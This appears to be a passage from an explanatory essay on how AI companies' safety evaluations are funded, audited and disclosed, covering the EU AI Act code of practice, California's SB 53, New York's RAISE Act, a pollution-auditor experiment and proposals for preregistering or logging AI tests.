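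Disclosures are also often missing. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received awards or fellowships, while a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, since one person may write many papers or none. Papers that named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests are better evidence of the problem. Those researchers weren't hiding the money, but apparently didn't think it counted as a competing interest.

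Even a complete declaration usually leaves out the terms of the funding. *What, Me Worry?* cites research in which scientists with industry funding were twice as likely as others to refuse requests for data or materials. A reader would learn more from being told who could delay the paper and how many other studies the funder had paid for.

### The rules for AI companies in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, document the tests and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most leading developers, but not Meta, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. Under the code, a company sends the Commission a report on each model, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs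 and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling prevents the company from picking the best examples within an evaluation, but the company can still pick the evaluation.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test released models and publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

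California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must say how much outsiders took part in the assessments, but they don't have to involve any. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

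Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist.

| Arrangement | Reveals how many tests the company ran? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who can keep findings from the public? |
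|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Not to the public | The company, within the code's rules | The company, which writes the public summary |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | The company, if it uses one | The company, within limits on redaction |
| White House commitment | Only if the audit covers it | The company | Depends on the audit's terms |
| Government institute's tests | Only the institute's own | The institute, if it has access | The institute, subject to any agreement with the company |
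| METR's work at Anthropic | Only what Anthropic shows METR | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Anthropic, by redaction |

The column on who chooses the evaluator may matter most, because an experiment has tested a change to it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from random assignment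 alone. AI safety has no equivalent of a second pollution reading, so a lenient auditor is harder to catch.

By refusing payment, METR copies only part of this arrangement, because it still needs the company's permission to return. A government institute has its own budget, but it too depends on companies for early access unless the law guarantees it. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions improves on the earlier veto over publication.

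### Registering AI evaluations in advance

None of these arrangements gives the public a full list of the tests a company has run. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed that language-processing researchers register their studies by answering a set of questions before they begin. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* goes further and suggests that the law could require technology companies to disclose what experiments they run, even if the results stay private.

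The same critique argues that registration may not be enough. Meta and a group of academics registered their studies of the 2020 US election in advance. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the same time, which reduced how much of it people saw during the study. The critique compares this to fitting filters on factory chimneys only while someone measures the pollution. A company can also run a study privately, see the results and then register it as if it were new.

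The harm from such a rehearsal depends on what the company learns from it. In the earlier example, a model misbehaves in 10% of runs on every version of a safety test. If the company registers a version that happened to come out clean, ten new runs have only a 35% chance of coming out clean again, so registration will usually expose the lucky result. But if the company has found a version on which the model misbehaves in only 1% of runs, ten new runs have a 90% chance of coming out clean, so registration won't correct for the choice of a convenient method.

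AI tests are also harder to register than drug trials. A drug trial takes years, while a company can run thousands of automated tests in a day and change the model between them. Testers looking for unknown failures often can't say in advance what they will try. For both reasons, an automatic log of every run would probably suit AI better than a plan for each one, provided that someone outside the company could check that the log was complete. If a company does register a plan, publishing the questions beforehand would let developers train a model to pass. The company could instead file the plan with a regulator or evaluator who keeps it sealed until the test is over.

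A duty to disclose tests might lead companies to run fewer of them, since a company can't be made to reveal a failure it never looked for. Drug regulators avoid this problem by requiring certain trials before approval. An AI regulator could likewise require companies to run a minimum set of tests and report the result of every run.
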